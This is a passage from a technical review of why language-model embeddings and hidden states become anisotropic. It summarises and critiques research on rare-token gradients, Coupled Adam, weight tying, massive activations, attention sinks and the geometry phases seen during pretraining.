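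Their theory starts with a token that never occurs and holds everything except its row w fixed, including the hidden states. The loss then depends on w only through

(1/M) Σᵢ ln(exp(hᵢ·w) + Cᵢ)

where M is the number of contexts and Cᵢ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens. Each term falls as hᵢ·w falls. Gao and colleagues define a uniformly negative direction as a vector v whose dot product with every hidden state is below zero. If such a v exists, moving w along it lowers every term at once and never stops helping, so the best w is infinitely long. They also prove that such directions form a convex set, so unused tokens tend to head off into the same cone.

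A uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For example, the hull of four points spread around the origin contains the origin, but it no longer does after all four points shift 10 units to the right.

Whether real hidden states meet this condition depends on the step just before W. In the translation model that step was layer normalization, which subtracts from each hidden state the average of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies coordinate j by a learned scale gⱼ and adds a learned bias bⱼ. After the subtraction the coordinates add up to zero. It follows that every output x satisfies

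Σⱼ xⱼ/gⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ/gⱼ

This equation describes a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions that contains all the hidden states. The surface contains the origin only if the right-hand side is exactly zero, which would almost never happen in unconstrained training. If the surface doesn't contain the origin, the hull doesn't either.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the push is strong. If the surface passes very close to the origin, the hidden states have hardly any offset in that direction and the push is weak. The proof also depends on LayerNorm's mean subtraction and bias. Llama, Qwen and many other recent families use RMSNorm, which only rescales, so whether they have a uniformly negative direction must be tested empirically.

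Real vocabularies contain rare tokens, not absent ones, and regularization keeps rows finite. To cover this case, Gao and colleagues split the loss into the part from sentences without the token and the part from sentences with it, which make up a fraction ε of the total. They assume that the loss on sentences without the token is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction by at least α. They also assume that the loss on sentences with the token is smaller than B in absolute value and never curves downward by more than β. If ε < α/(α + β), then

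|w* − w*_ε|² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

where w* is the best row when one ignores the sentences that contain the token, and w*_ε is the best row for the full loss. With α = β = B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the two are at most 0.063 apart. Two rare tokens share nearly all the sentences that contain neither, so their best rows should be close to each other.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that the loss is strongly convex with constant α. For an absent token, the loss flattens out as w moves along a uniformly negative direction, so without regularization it is not strongly convex. An L2 penalty on the weights adds some curvature, but if the penalty is small, α is small, and the bound applies only to extremely rare tokens. The theory also finds the optimum for one row with all other weights fixed, so it does not describe the path an optimizer takes when all the weights change together.

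Gao and colleagues proposed a penalty on the cosines between rows. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, proved that this penalty is not enough to rule out representation degeneration.

### A shared drift and the role of rare tokens

In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) started from the same gradient but disputed that the rows form a cone. In each context, the row of the token that occurred moves toward h, and every other row moves in the direction of −h. They called this the common enemy effect. Over training, these movements add up to a component that all the rows share. On this account, the rows form a round cloud centered away from the origin, like cloud A.

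These results concern the rows of embedding matrices. Hidden states can stay very uneven after centering, as those of Qwen3-8B do.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of frequency by intervening in training. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and sorted the vocabulary into frequent, medium and rare groups. Plots of the embedding rows from early training showed the rare group moving away from the rest first, and the other groups following. They then retrained the model with the rare rows frozen at their random starting values. The table gives the partition-function ratio, where 1 is isotropic, and the perplexity for each token group.

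| Token group | Share of vocabulary | Ratio, normal training | Ratio, rare rows frozen | Perplexity, normal training | Perplexity, rare rows frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 30% | 0.426 | 0.840 | 16.58 | 16.48 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.286 | 0.651 | 224.24 | 233.92 |
| Rare | 20% | 0.198 | 0.831 | 813.76 | 3,017.53 |
| All | 100% | 0.293 | 0.739 | 20.77 | 20.78 |

The rare group's improvement means little, because frozen random rows are isotropic to begin with. The important result is that the frequent rows' ratio nearly doubled when the rare rows were frozen, even though the frequent rows trained normally in both runs. In further runs, Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare rows partway through training. Each time, the rare rows' ratio fell steeply, the frequent rows' ratio fell after it, and the cosines between the two groups rose.

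They also split the gradient on a rare token's row according to which kind of token occurred. Contexts where the rare token itself occurred pull its row closer. Contexts where a different rare token occurred push it away, as do the far more numerous contexts where a more common token occurred. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens barely changed the ratio for the whole matrix (from 0.293 to 0.317). Blocking the push from common tokens raised the ratio and made perplexity on rare tokens almost ten times lower.

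Yu and colleagues turned this into a training method that weakens the push in proportion to how rarely a token has occurred in recent batches. In their language-modeling test, the ratio rose from 0.377 to 0.813 and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The drop in rare-token perplexity overstates the improvement. The push lowers the predicted probability of rare tokens, so weakening it probably raises their probability everywhere. Perplexity on rare tokens is measured only where one occurs, so a model can lower it by predicting them too often. This makes predictions slightly worse where frequent tokens occur, and perplexity on those tokens rose from 13.30 to 13.35.

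### Why Adam moves the mean row

The common enemy effect leaves out the sizes of the pushes. In one context the gradients on all the rows add up to

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)h = (1 − 1)h = 0

The row of the token that occurred moves toward h exactly as far as all the other rows together move away. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) concluded in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that plain gradient descent, which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, therefore leaves the mean row where it started, even though individual rows move. The same holds with momentum, because a running average of gradients that sum to zero across rows also sums to zero.

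Language models almost always train with Adam or a variant of it, however, and Adam does not treat all rows alike. For every coordinate of every row, it keeps a running average aᵢ of the gradient and a running average vᵢ of the squared gradient. The update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η aᵢ / (√vᵢ + δ)

where η is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √vᵢ gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise take.

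The effect is clearest at the first step. After Adam's bias correction, aᵢ equals the gradient and vᵢ equals its square, so each coordinate moves by η regardless of the gradient's size. In the three-token example, the first row moves by η(1, 1) and each of the others by −η(1, 1), even though the second row's gradient is many times larger than the third's. The mean row therefore moves by −η(1, 1)/3. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a single context, one row would move toward h and the other 49,999 would move away from it by the same distance.

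Later in training, vᵢ reflects a longer history. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured it in several models and found it roughly proportional to token frequency. A linear fit explained 85% of the variation on average. The multiplier on the gradient is then proportional to one over the square root of the frequency, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets a multiplier 100 times as large. Adam thus restores much of the common push on rare rows that the small factor pᵢ would otherwise have made negligible. This fits the experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which blocking the push on rare rows kept the other rows from drifting.

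Coupled Adam replaces vᵢ, for the embedding rows only, by its average over the vocabulary:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η aᵢ / (√v̄ + δ), with v̄ = (1/V) Σⱼ vⱼ

All rows now have the same multiplier in a given coordinate, so the updates sum to zero again. The rest of the model trains with ordinary Adam.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in this rule. The smaller models had 125, 355 and 760 million parameters and were trained on 5, 10 or 20 billion tokens, with three runs of each combination. The larger models had 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained once each on either roughly the compute-optimal number of tokens or four times as many. Each table cell gives the value with Adam, then with Coupled Adam. The relative offset is the length of the mean row divided by the average row length.

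| Parameters | Tokens | Partition-function ratio | Relative offset | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 3.03 / 2.97 |
| 355M | 20B | 0.25 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 2.79 / 2.75 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.28 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.01 | 2.68 / 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.50 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 2.433 / 2.448 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.09 | 2.278 / 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.06 | 2.257 / 2.273 |
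| 2.6B | 210B | 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.14 | 2.131 / 2.129 |

The offset shrank in every pair, which is strong evidence that Adam's per-row scaling causes most of it in these matrices. Plain gradient descent with momentum also produced a much smaller offset in the embedding rows of the 125-million-parameter model. After 20 billion tokens, the mean row had a length of 0.01, compared with 2.14 under Adam.

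The benefit for prediction is much less certain. Coupled Adam made the larger models slightly worse on the smaller datasets. On the larger datasets it lowered the loss by only 0.001 and 0.002, and with one run each, such differences can't be distinguished from chance. The effect should be small, because an offset shared by all rows cancels in the softmax. The offset does affect the cosines between rows, and Coupled Adam greatly improved their correlation with human ratings of word similarity, from 0.05 to 0.57 in the 125-million-parameter model.

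Another experiment in the same paper shows that the isotropy score can be low even when the offset is small. It multiplied the shared average v̄ by different powers of two, which changes how fast the embedding rows learn. Over this range, the partition-function ratio of the 125-million-parameter model fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. Where the ratio was 0.01, the relative offset was only 0.06, but the rows were about 22 units long on average by the reported figures, compared with about 2.6 under ordinary Adam. This low ratio therefore mostly reflects the length of the rows, whereas the ratio of 0.10 under Adam mostly reflects an offset.

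Some offset remained under Coupled Adam, and it grew with model size and training data. The proof covers only the gradients that reach the embedding rows through the output layer. With tied weights, each row also receives a gradient through its use as an input embedding, and those gradients need not add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspected that this caused the remaining offset but did not train untied models to check. They measured only the embedding matrix, so their experiments don't show whether Coupled Adam also reduces the offset of the hidden states.

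### Frequent tokens, curvature and gradients at the hidden states

An offset is only one form of anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues propose how token frequency could also produce dominant directions, starting with embeddings and ending with hidden states.

Bernas and colleagues followed each token's input embedding across checkpoints, leaving out the beginning of training, and computed its average distance from its mean position. In four Pythia and two SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. In two EuroBERT models the correlation was weak or absent, at −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter version and 0.1 for the 610-million-parameter one. EuroBERT learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and its training data balance many languages. Bernas and colleagues suggest that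 either difference might explain the result.

They interpret the movement as random variation around a settled position. It could also be continuing drift, because a row that moves steadily in one direction also ends up far from its average position. Adam's larger multipliers for rare tokens would produce this pattern. The theory also builds on earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, but this relation depends on the optimizer. In the largest models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, the correlation between a row's length and its token's frequency was −0.52 with Adam and +0.69 with Coupled Adam.

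The theoretical argument rests on three assumptions. First, near a reference point, vectors with related meanings lie close to a smooth surface that has fewer than d dimensions and does not fold back close to itself. Second, the surface's curvature is bounded. Third, the density of vectors depends only on their straight-line distance t from the reference point and falls as t grows, quickly for frequent tokens.

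On a curved surface, the path along the surface is longer than the straight line between its ends. If r is the length of the path and κ measures the curvature in its direction, then for short paths

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

On a circle of radius 1, where the curvature κ is 1, a path of length 1 spans a straight-line distance of 0.959, while a path of length 0.1 spans 0.09996. At a given distance t, there is more surface in strongly curved directions, so more of the sampled vectors lie in those directions. But this effect shrinks with t² and nearly vanishes when most vectors lie very close to the reference point, so a sample of frequent tokens would look almost flat.

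When a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is the error signal at the output times x. Bernas and colleagues subtract the reference point from x and split the difference into a tangent part, which lies along the plane touching the surface at that point, and a part perpendicular to it. If the tangent part has a small length t, the perpendicular part has a length on the order of t². On a unit circle, for example, moving 0.1 along the tangent leaves a gap of about 0.005 to the circle. Weight updates should therefore mostly change how the layer responds to tangent directions. Later activations would then depend more on those directions and strengthen the bias further.

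The step from activations to gradients is incomplete. The derivation shows that the tangent gradient is at most proportional to t and the other gradient at most proportional to t². These upper limits do not determine the ratio between them, because contributions to the tangent gradient from different tokens could cancel. The paper also describes the analysis as local and most applicable early in training. Because the analysis subtracts the reference point throughout, it can explain dominant directions but not a common offset.

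To test the prediction, Bernas and colleagues used ten models, including Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo and EuroBERT, and worked with hidden states instead of embeddings. For each chosen layer and token, they pooled the token's hidden states from the first 30% of training, centered them and took the leading principal components as a stand-in for the tangent plane. They then built the matrix

B = Σⱼ eⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ

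from the error signals eⱼ, the hidden states xⱼ and the early mean μ, and measured how much of its squared size fell in those directions, per dimension. As a control, they made the same measurement for equally many directions at right angles to the first set.

In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the leading components had 59 times as much gradient energy as the control directions early in training and 22 times as much in the last 30%. In EuroBERT-610M, the ratio fell from 21 to 2.3. Removing the leading components made the gradients more isotropic in most cases. Early in training, removing them raised the isotropy score in EuroBERT-610M's middle layer by 24%, while removing the control directions lowered it by 0.2%. Late in training, removing the leading components made the gradients slightly less isotropic in a few layers of the Pythia models.

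The controls match the leading principal components in number but not in variance, which weakens the test considerably. The leading components are the directions in which xⱼ − μ is largest. Because B contains xⱼ − μ as a factor, it would be largest along those directions even if the error signals were unrelated to the hidden states. High ratios are therefore expected wherever hidden states have dominant directions, whether these come from curvature, frequency or a few very large coordinates. The measurements do support the idea that uneven hidden states produce uneven weight updates, which could maintain dominant directions once they exist.

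## How attention and very large activations produce anisotropy inside the network

Token frequency helps to explain why the rows of W share an offset, but it can't be the only cause of anisotropy in hidden states, because transformers without a large vocabulary of rare tokens are often anisotropic too. Other possible causes inside the network are attention, normalization and a few extremely large activations that most language models produce at the first token of a text.

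### Anisotropy without rare words

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, a separate paper from their work on saturation, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured anisotropy in five language models that read characters or bytes. CharacterBERT and CANINE-s still learn by predicting words or word pieces, while CANINE-c, MANTa-LM and ByT5 predict characters or bytes. They ran text from WikiText-103 through each model and computed the average cosine similarity at every layer. All five models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the three that predict characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic than the other two.

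Speech and image models gave similar results. The speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among four image transformers, BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, MiT was isotropic, and ViT had low averages throughout. Most convolutional image networks were isotropic, which is some evidence that attention contributes to anisotropy. Batch normalization could also explain the isotropy of some of these networks, because it subtracts a mean computed over many inputs and so removes an offset, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it.

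These comparisons don't completely rule out frequency. Letters and bytes also have uneven frequencies, and Whisper learns to write out text tokens. DeiT is a cleaner case because it learns to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that are about equally common. But MiT and ViT use self-attention and show little anisotropy, so "inherent" is too strong for the paper's results.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether layers whose mean hidden-state vector is longer have higher average cosines. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2, HuBERT and a few other models, and concluded that anisotropy does not always come from a common offset. The test can't support that conclusion, because the length of the unnormalized mean also depends on the lengths of the individual hidden states, which vary across layers. A high average cosine always reflects an offset of the normalized vectors.

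### How attention could favor an offset

Each attention head multiplies the hidden states by three matrices to give every token a query q, a key k and a value v. The score for token i attending to token j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k, where d_k is the number of coordinates in a key. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention is called sharp when most of the weight falls on a few tokens. Sharp attention requires large differences between scores.

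Godey and colleagues took an untrained transformer block, initialized like BERT, and added the same vector to every input. As they made this vector longer, the queries and keys grew longer and attention became sharper, though the effect was slight for short vectors. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs, regardless of the added vector's length.

Godey and colleagues then followed real training through checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models. In almost every head, the mean query and the mean key came to lie along the same line, pointing the same way in the first layers and opposite ways in the last ones. Such alignment is very unlikely by chance in a head with 64 dimensions. Attention also became sharper in every layer during training. They propose that training favors sharp attention, that aligned means make sharp attention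 easier to reach by increasing the dot products, and that the resulting drift makes the hidden states anisotropic.

The alignment cannot sharpen attention by itself, however. Let q̄ and k̄ be the mean query and key, and q′ and k′ the remainders. Then

qᵢ·kⱼ = q̄·k̄ + q′ᵢ·k̄ + q̄·k′ⱼ + q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ

For a given token i, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax and the mean key has no effect on the attention weights. The mean query affects the weights through q̄·k′ⱼ, which leads every token to favor the same keys regardless of its content.

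The link to hidden states is also uncertain. BERT adds a learned bias to every query, so the mean query can grow even if the hidden states have no offset. BERT also normalizes after each block, whereas most current models normalize before it. In these newer models, a very long shared vector would make the normalized inputs nearly identical, which would make attention flatter. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations and do not prove what causes anisotropy.

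### The Pythia counterexample

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, argued that the larger Pythia models are isotropic. They computed the average cosine similarity over every token in several parts of the training corpus, at every layer of five Pythia models. They also computed the partition-function ratio for the embedding and unembedding matrices of all eight model sizes.

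The 6.9-billion-parameter model had an average cosine of only 0.14 at its output. The ratio for W was between 0.73 and 0.82 in every model with at least 410 million parameters, compared with at most 0.52 in earlier work. Centering brought this ratio close to 1. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models were strongly anisotropic by both measures.

In the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the average cosine similarity was high in the middle layers and fell sharply only in the last transformer layer and the final normalization. In the two smallest models, it was low in the middle layers and jumped at the end. In the 410-million-parameter model, it stayed fairly low through most layers.

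The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Godey and colleagues looked for high cosine similarities in any layer, and by that test the larger Pythia models are anisotropic. Machina and Mercer based their claim mainly on the last layer and on W. Their results show that a transformer trained in the usual way can have a small offset at its output even when it has a large one in its middle layers.

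### What normalization does to a common offset

Machina and Mercer attribute the low cosines at the output to the final LayerNorm. This step resembles centering, but it subtracts the average of each hidden state's own coordinates, not the mean hidden state. It can therefore remove an offset only to the extent that the offset is the same in every coordinate.

In Cloud A, the round cloud with 1,000 dimensions and an offset of length 100, LayerNorm's effect depends on how the offset is spread across coordinates. If the offset is about 3.2 in every coordinate, LayerNorm removes it by subtracting the average coordinate, and the average cosine falls from 0.91 to about 0. If the offset is 100 in a single coordinate, the average coordinate is only about 0.1, so subtracting it changes almost nothing and the average cosine stays at 0.91. The rescaling in RMSNorm leaves every cosine unchanged, so it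 removes neither offset.

The learned scale in both kinds of normalization can shrink or enlarge the coordinates that carry the offset. LayerNorm's learned bias is the same for every token, so it can create an offset where there was none.

Machina and Mercer found that in the large Pythia models, the final LayerNorm's bias vector stayed small relative to its scale vector, and cosine similarities between hidden states fell as the states passed through that layer. In the 70-million-parameter model, the bias and scale both grew as isotropy declined. Because a small bias can't cancel a large shared offset, the fall in cosine similarities in the large models must come mostly from the mean subtraction or the scale. Machina and Mercer describe the large models as optimizing the final LayerNorm for isotropy, but offer no theory of why only these models would do so.

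The position of the normalization seems to have little effect on W. When Kulkarni and colleagues moved it from before each block to after it, the effective rank of W, as a percentage of its maximum, rose by 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points in the two model sizes they tested.

### Shared or separate matrices

Machina and Mercer suspected that the large Pythia models are isotropic because their embedding and unembedding matrices are separate (untied). According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 use two.

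Machina and Mercer based this on a comparison of finished models. The larger Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which have separate input and output embedding matrices, were more isotropic than OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, which they list as tied. But the two smallest Pythia models also have separate matrices, and they were the most anisotropic. GPT-NeoX-20B was also clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models, despite its similar design and training. Machina and Mercer therefore called for a controlled test.

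Kulkarni and colleagues later ran one on small models. They measured W, and expressed its effective rank as a percentage of the maximum.

| Non-embedding parameters | Matrices | Effective rank | Average cosine | Partition-function ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | Tied | 56.2% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 6.78 |
| 4M | Untied | 48.7% | 0.91 | 0.46 | 6.68 |
| 28M | Tied | 81.0% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 5.00 |
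| 28M | Untied | 74.4% | 0.79 | 0.44 | 4.97 |
| 75M | Tied | 87.6% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 4.59 |
| 75M | Untied | 84.6% | 0.66 | 0.40 | 4.62 |

The tied matrix was more isotropic at every size and by every measure, the opposite of what Machina and Mercer expected. Their suggestion was about much larger models, so the table doesn't refute it, but no controlled experiment supports it yet.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) seems to point the other way, reporting that nearly all the models with very similar token embeddings are tied. But it compares input embeddings, and tying changes those. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that a tied matrix resembles the unembedding matrix of a comparable untied model more than that model's input embeddings, because gradients from the output layer dominate early in training. A tied model's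 input embeddings therefore take on the geometry of an output matrix, and they can be more anisotropic than an untied model's even if tying makes W more isotropic.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A few enormous values account for much of the anisotropy in the middle layers. Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier dimensions in BERT-sized models in 2021, and Puccetti and colleagues linked them to token frequency in 2022. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues systematically described a more extreme form in larger models, called massive activations. These are at least a thousand times larger than usual and occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, mostly the first token in the text and delimiters such as periods and line breaks.

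A massive activation at one token in a thousand adds a lot of variance along one direction but hardly affects the average cosine similarity, unlike an outlier dimension that is large for every token.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where massive activations come from in models from the Llama and Qwen families. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward network in layer 7 adds the huge values, and the feed-forward networks in layers 35 and 36 cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, so the massive activations persist. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer.

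The feed-forward networks in these models compute two linear functions of the normalized hidden state h, pass one through a smooth gate, and multiply the results coordinate by coordinate. A final matrix combines the products. For a token with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, the gate returns almost exactly its input, so the output is close to a quadratic function of h. In an affected coordinate k, it is approximately

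λₖ(s·h)² = λₖ d cos²θ

where λₖ is very large, s is a direction of length 1 and θ is the angle between s and h. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an output 324 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.05. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. An attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in the early layers this turns its hidden state toward s. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry in first position, and in each of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the entries produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly characters so rare that training had barely changed their embeddings. Periods and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

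The trigger for massive activations may vary between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward network. Massive activations appear when that coordinate passes a threshold. The paper also reports that an explanation published earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

### From one long token to a dominant direction

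Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long hidden state is enough to create a dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then the largest singular value σ₁ of the uncentered table of hidden states satisfies

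σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections onto any one direction, so it is at least M + αR, the sum for the first token's direction. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the top direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). For example, suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. Even if α is 0, one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total.

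Such a token barely affects average cosine similarity, because normalization gives every hidden state the same length. This can explain why two results for Pythia-410M seem to conflict. Machina and Mercer found fairly low cosines in most of its layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that a single direction accounts for nearly everything in layers 5 to 15. This dominant direction emerges by about step 1,000 of 143,000, long before late training.

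Centering doesn't remove the dominant direction. In the example, the mean vector has a length of about 1, so subtracting it barely shortens the first token's vector. If a sample includes first tokens, they could explain why two components cover 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. The model's average cosine of 0.99 also requires an offset among the ordinary tokens, because random pairs rarely include a first token.

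To test whether massive activations cause the anisotropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of that token's hidden state then stayed within a factor of two of the others. The normalized entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when one direction dominates, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations arise in more than one layer, and they had to remove all of them for the removal to have its full effect.

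### Attention sinks and models without massive activations

In most large language models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can attend to the sink and add almost nothing to the hidden states.

Massive activations make it easier for heads to attend strongly to the first token. RMSNorm divides that token's hidden state by its huge length, which leaves all but the few giant coordinates close to zero. The normalized state is almost the same in every text, and so is the key computed from it. A head can then learn a mean query that gives this key a high score, making the term q̄·k′ⱼ large. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation from Llama 3 8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from at least 85%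 to zero.

Models trained without massive activations from the start can also form sinks. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each, and the table shows some of their designs. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing by the vector's length, and a gate multiplies an attention head's output by a factor that depends on the current hidden state.

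| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| RMSNorm after each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, with a gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Every alternative design greatly reduced the largest activation, and none had higher perplexity than the standard one. Removing massive activations from a trained model is riskier, because its other weights have adapted to them. Sun and colleagues cite 2024 work by Oh and colleagues in which disturbing the weights tied to massive activations made performance collapse.

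The table reports activation sizes, not cosines or effective rank. Smaller activations remove one source of dominant directions, but ordinary tokens could still share a large offset.

The size of the largest activation is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts text. Removing weight decay raised it from 3,818 to 12,275 and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context raised it to 38,470 but left perplexity at 10.1.

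## How the geometry changes over pretraining

Most of the measurements so far describe finished models, but checkpoints let researchers follow the geometry through a training run. While the loss falls almost steadily, the hidden states first concentrate in a few directions, then spread out, then concentrate again. The second concentration also happens in models that keep improving, so a late rise in anisotropy is not by itself a sign of saturation.

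### Three phases

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters through about 4 trillion training tokens, and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through their 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each passage.

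They computed two numbers from the variances along the principal components. RankMe is the effective rank in its variance form. The other, αReQ, is the exponent α in a power law fitted to the variances:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

If α is 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first component's variance, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. In 1,000 dimensions, variances that follow the power law exactly have an effective rank of about 787 when α is 0.5, 180 when α is 1, and 5 when α is 2. Unlike effective rank, α does not grow with the hidden dimension, so it is easier to compare across model sizes.

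Both measures changed direction twice. In the first phase, while the learning rate was still ramping up, the hidden states collapsed onto a few dominant directions. In the second, which Li and colleagues call entropy-seeking, the effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, which they call compression-seeking, it fell again as the variance concentrated along the leading components. The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers and with other datasets, sample sizes and passage lengths. After these phases, OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression late in its run.

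### What improves in each phase

Li and colleagues investigated what the Pythia models were learning by comparing the models' probabilities with those of an n-gram model, which looks up the last few tokens in the training corpus and counts what followed them. Their n-gram model used the longest match, which was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Much of what a model learns while its effective rank grows therefore seems to be short-range statistics.

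Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy stayed low until about the time the n-gram correlation levelled off, then rose steeply. Most of the gain therefore came during compression. Li and colleagues connect this to the longer-range dependencies that TriviaQA requires.

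They also report negative correlations between SciQ accuracy and effective rank across checkpoints, from −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models. This is weak evidence of a link, because any quantity that mostly rises during training will correlate negatively with any quantity that mostly falls. The very small p-values were also calculated as if successive checkpoints of one model were independent observations.

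In a more informative test, Li and colleagues removed the leading principal components from the finished models' hidden states, or kept only those components, and measured SciQ accuracy again. Questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
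| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The directions with the most variance were almost useless on their own, and the models performed nearly as well without them. The useful information stays spread over many directions with little variance, so compression toward dominant directions can't mean that this information moves into them.

### A proposed cause

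Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. Let F be the table of hidden states, with one row per training example, and let E be the table of errors, predicted probabilities minus actual outcomes. If the inputs are orthonormal, so that learning one example does not disturb another, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dF/dt = −EW and dW/dt = −EᵀF

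From these equations, FᵀF and WᵀW change at exactly the same rate. If they start out equal they stay equal, which means that F and W have the same singular values σᵢ and the same principal directions in the d-dimensional space. Each singular value then follows

dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

where gᵢ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction i. Directions that are already large therefore tend to change fastest, and at the start the most common class sets the pace.

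In the simulation, the frequent classes separated first. The space then expanded as predictions for those classes became more confident. Finally, the rare classes began to separate, but because the model had fewer dimensions than classes, they had to share existing directions, and the gap between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues grew. When Li and colleagues made the classes equally common, or gave the model enough dimensions for all of them, the space only expanded and levelled off.

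The equation produces compression only if gᵢ is larger in the dominant directions, and only the simulation supports that condition. If gᵢ were the same in every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage and the effective rank would not change. The model also leaves out attention, nonlinear layers and Adam's larger steps for rare tokens. It shows that skewed frequencies and a small d can produce the three phases, but the cause in real models is still unknown.

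### The middle layers and intrinsic dimension

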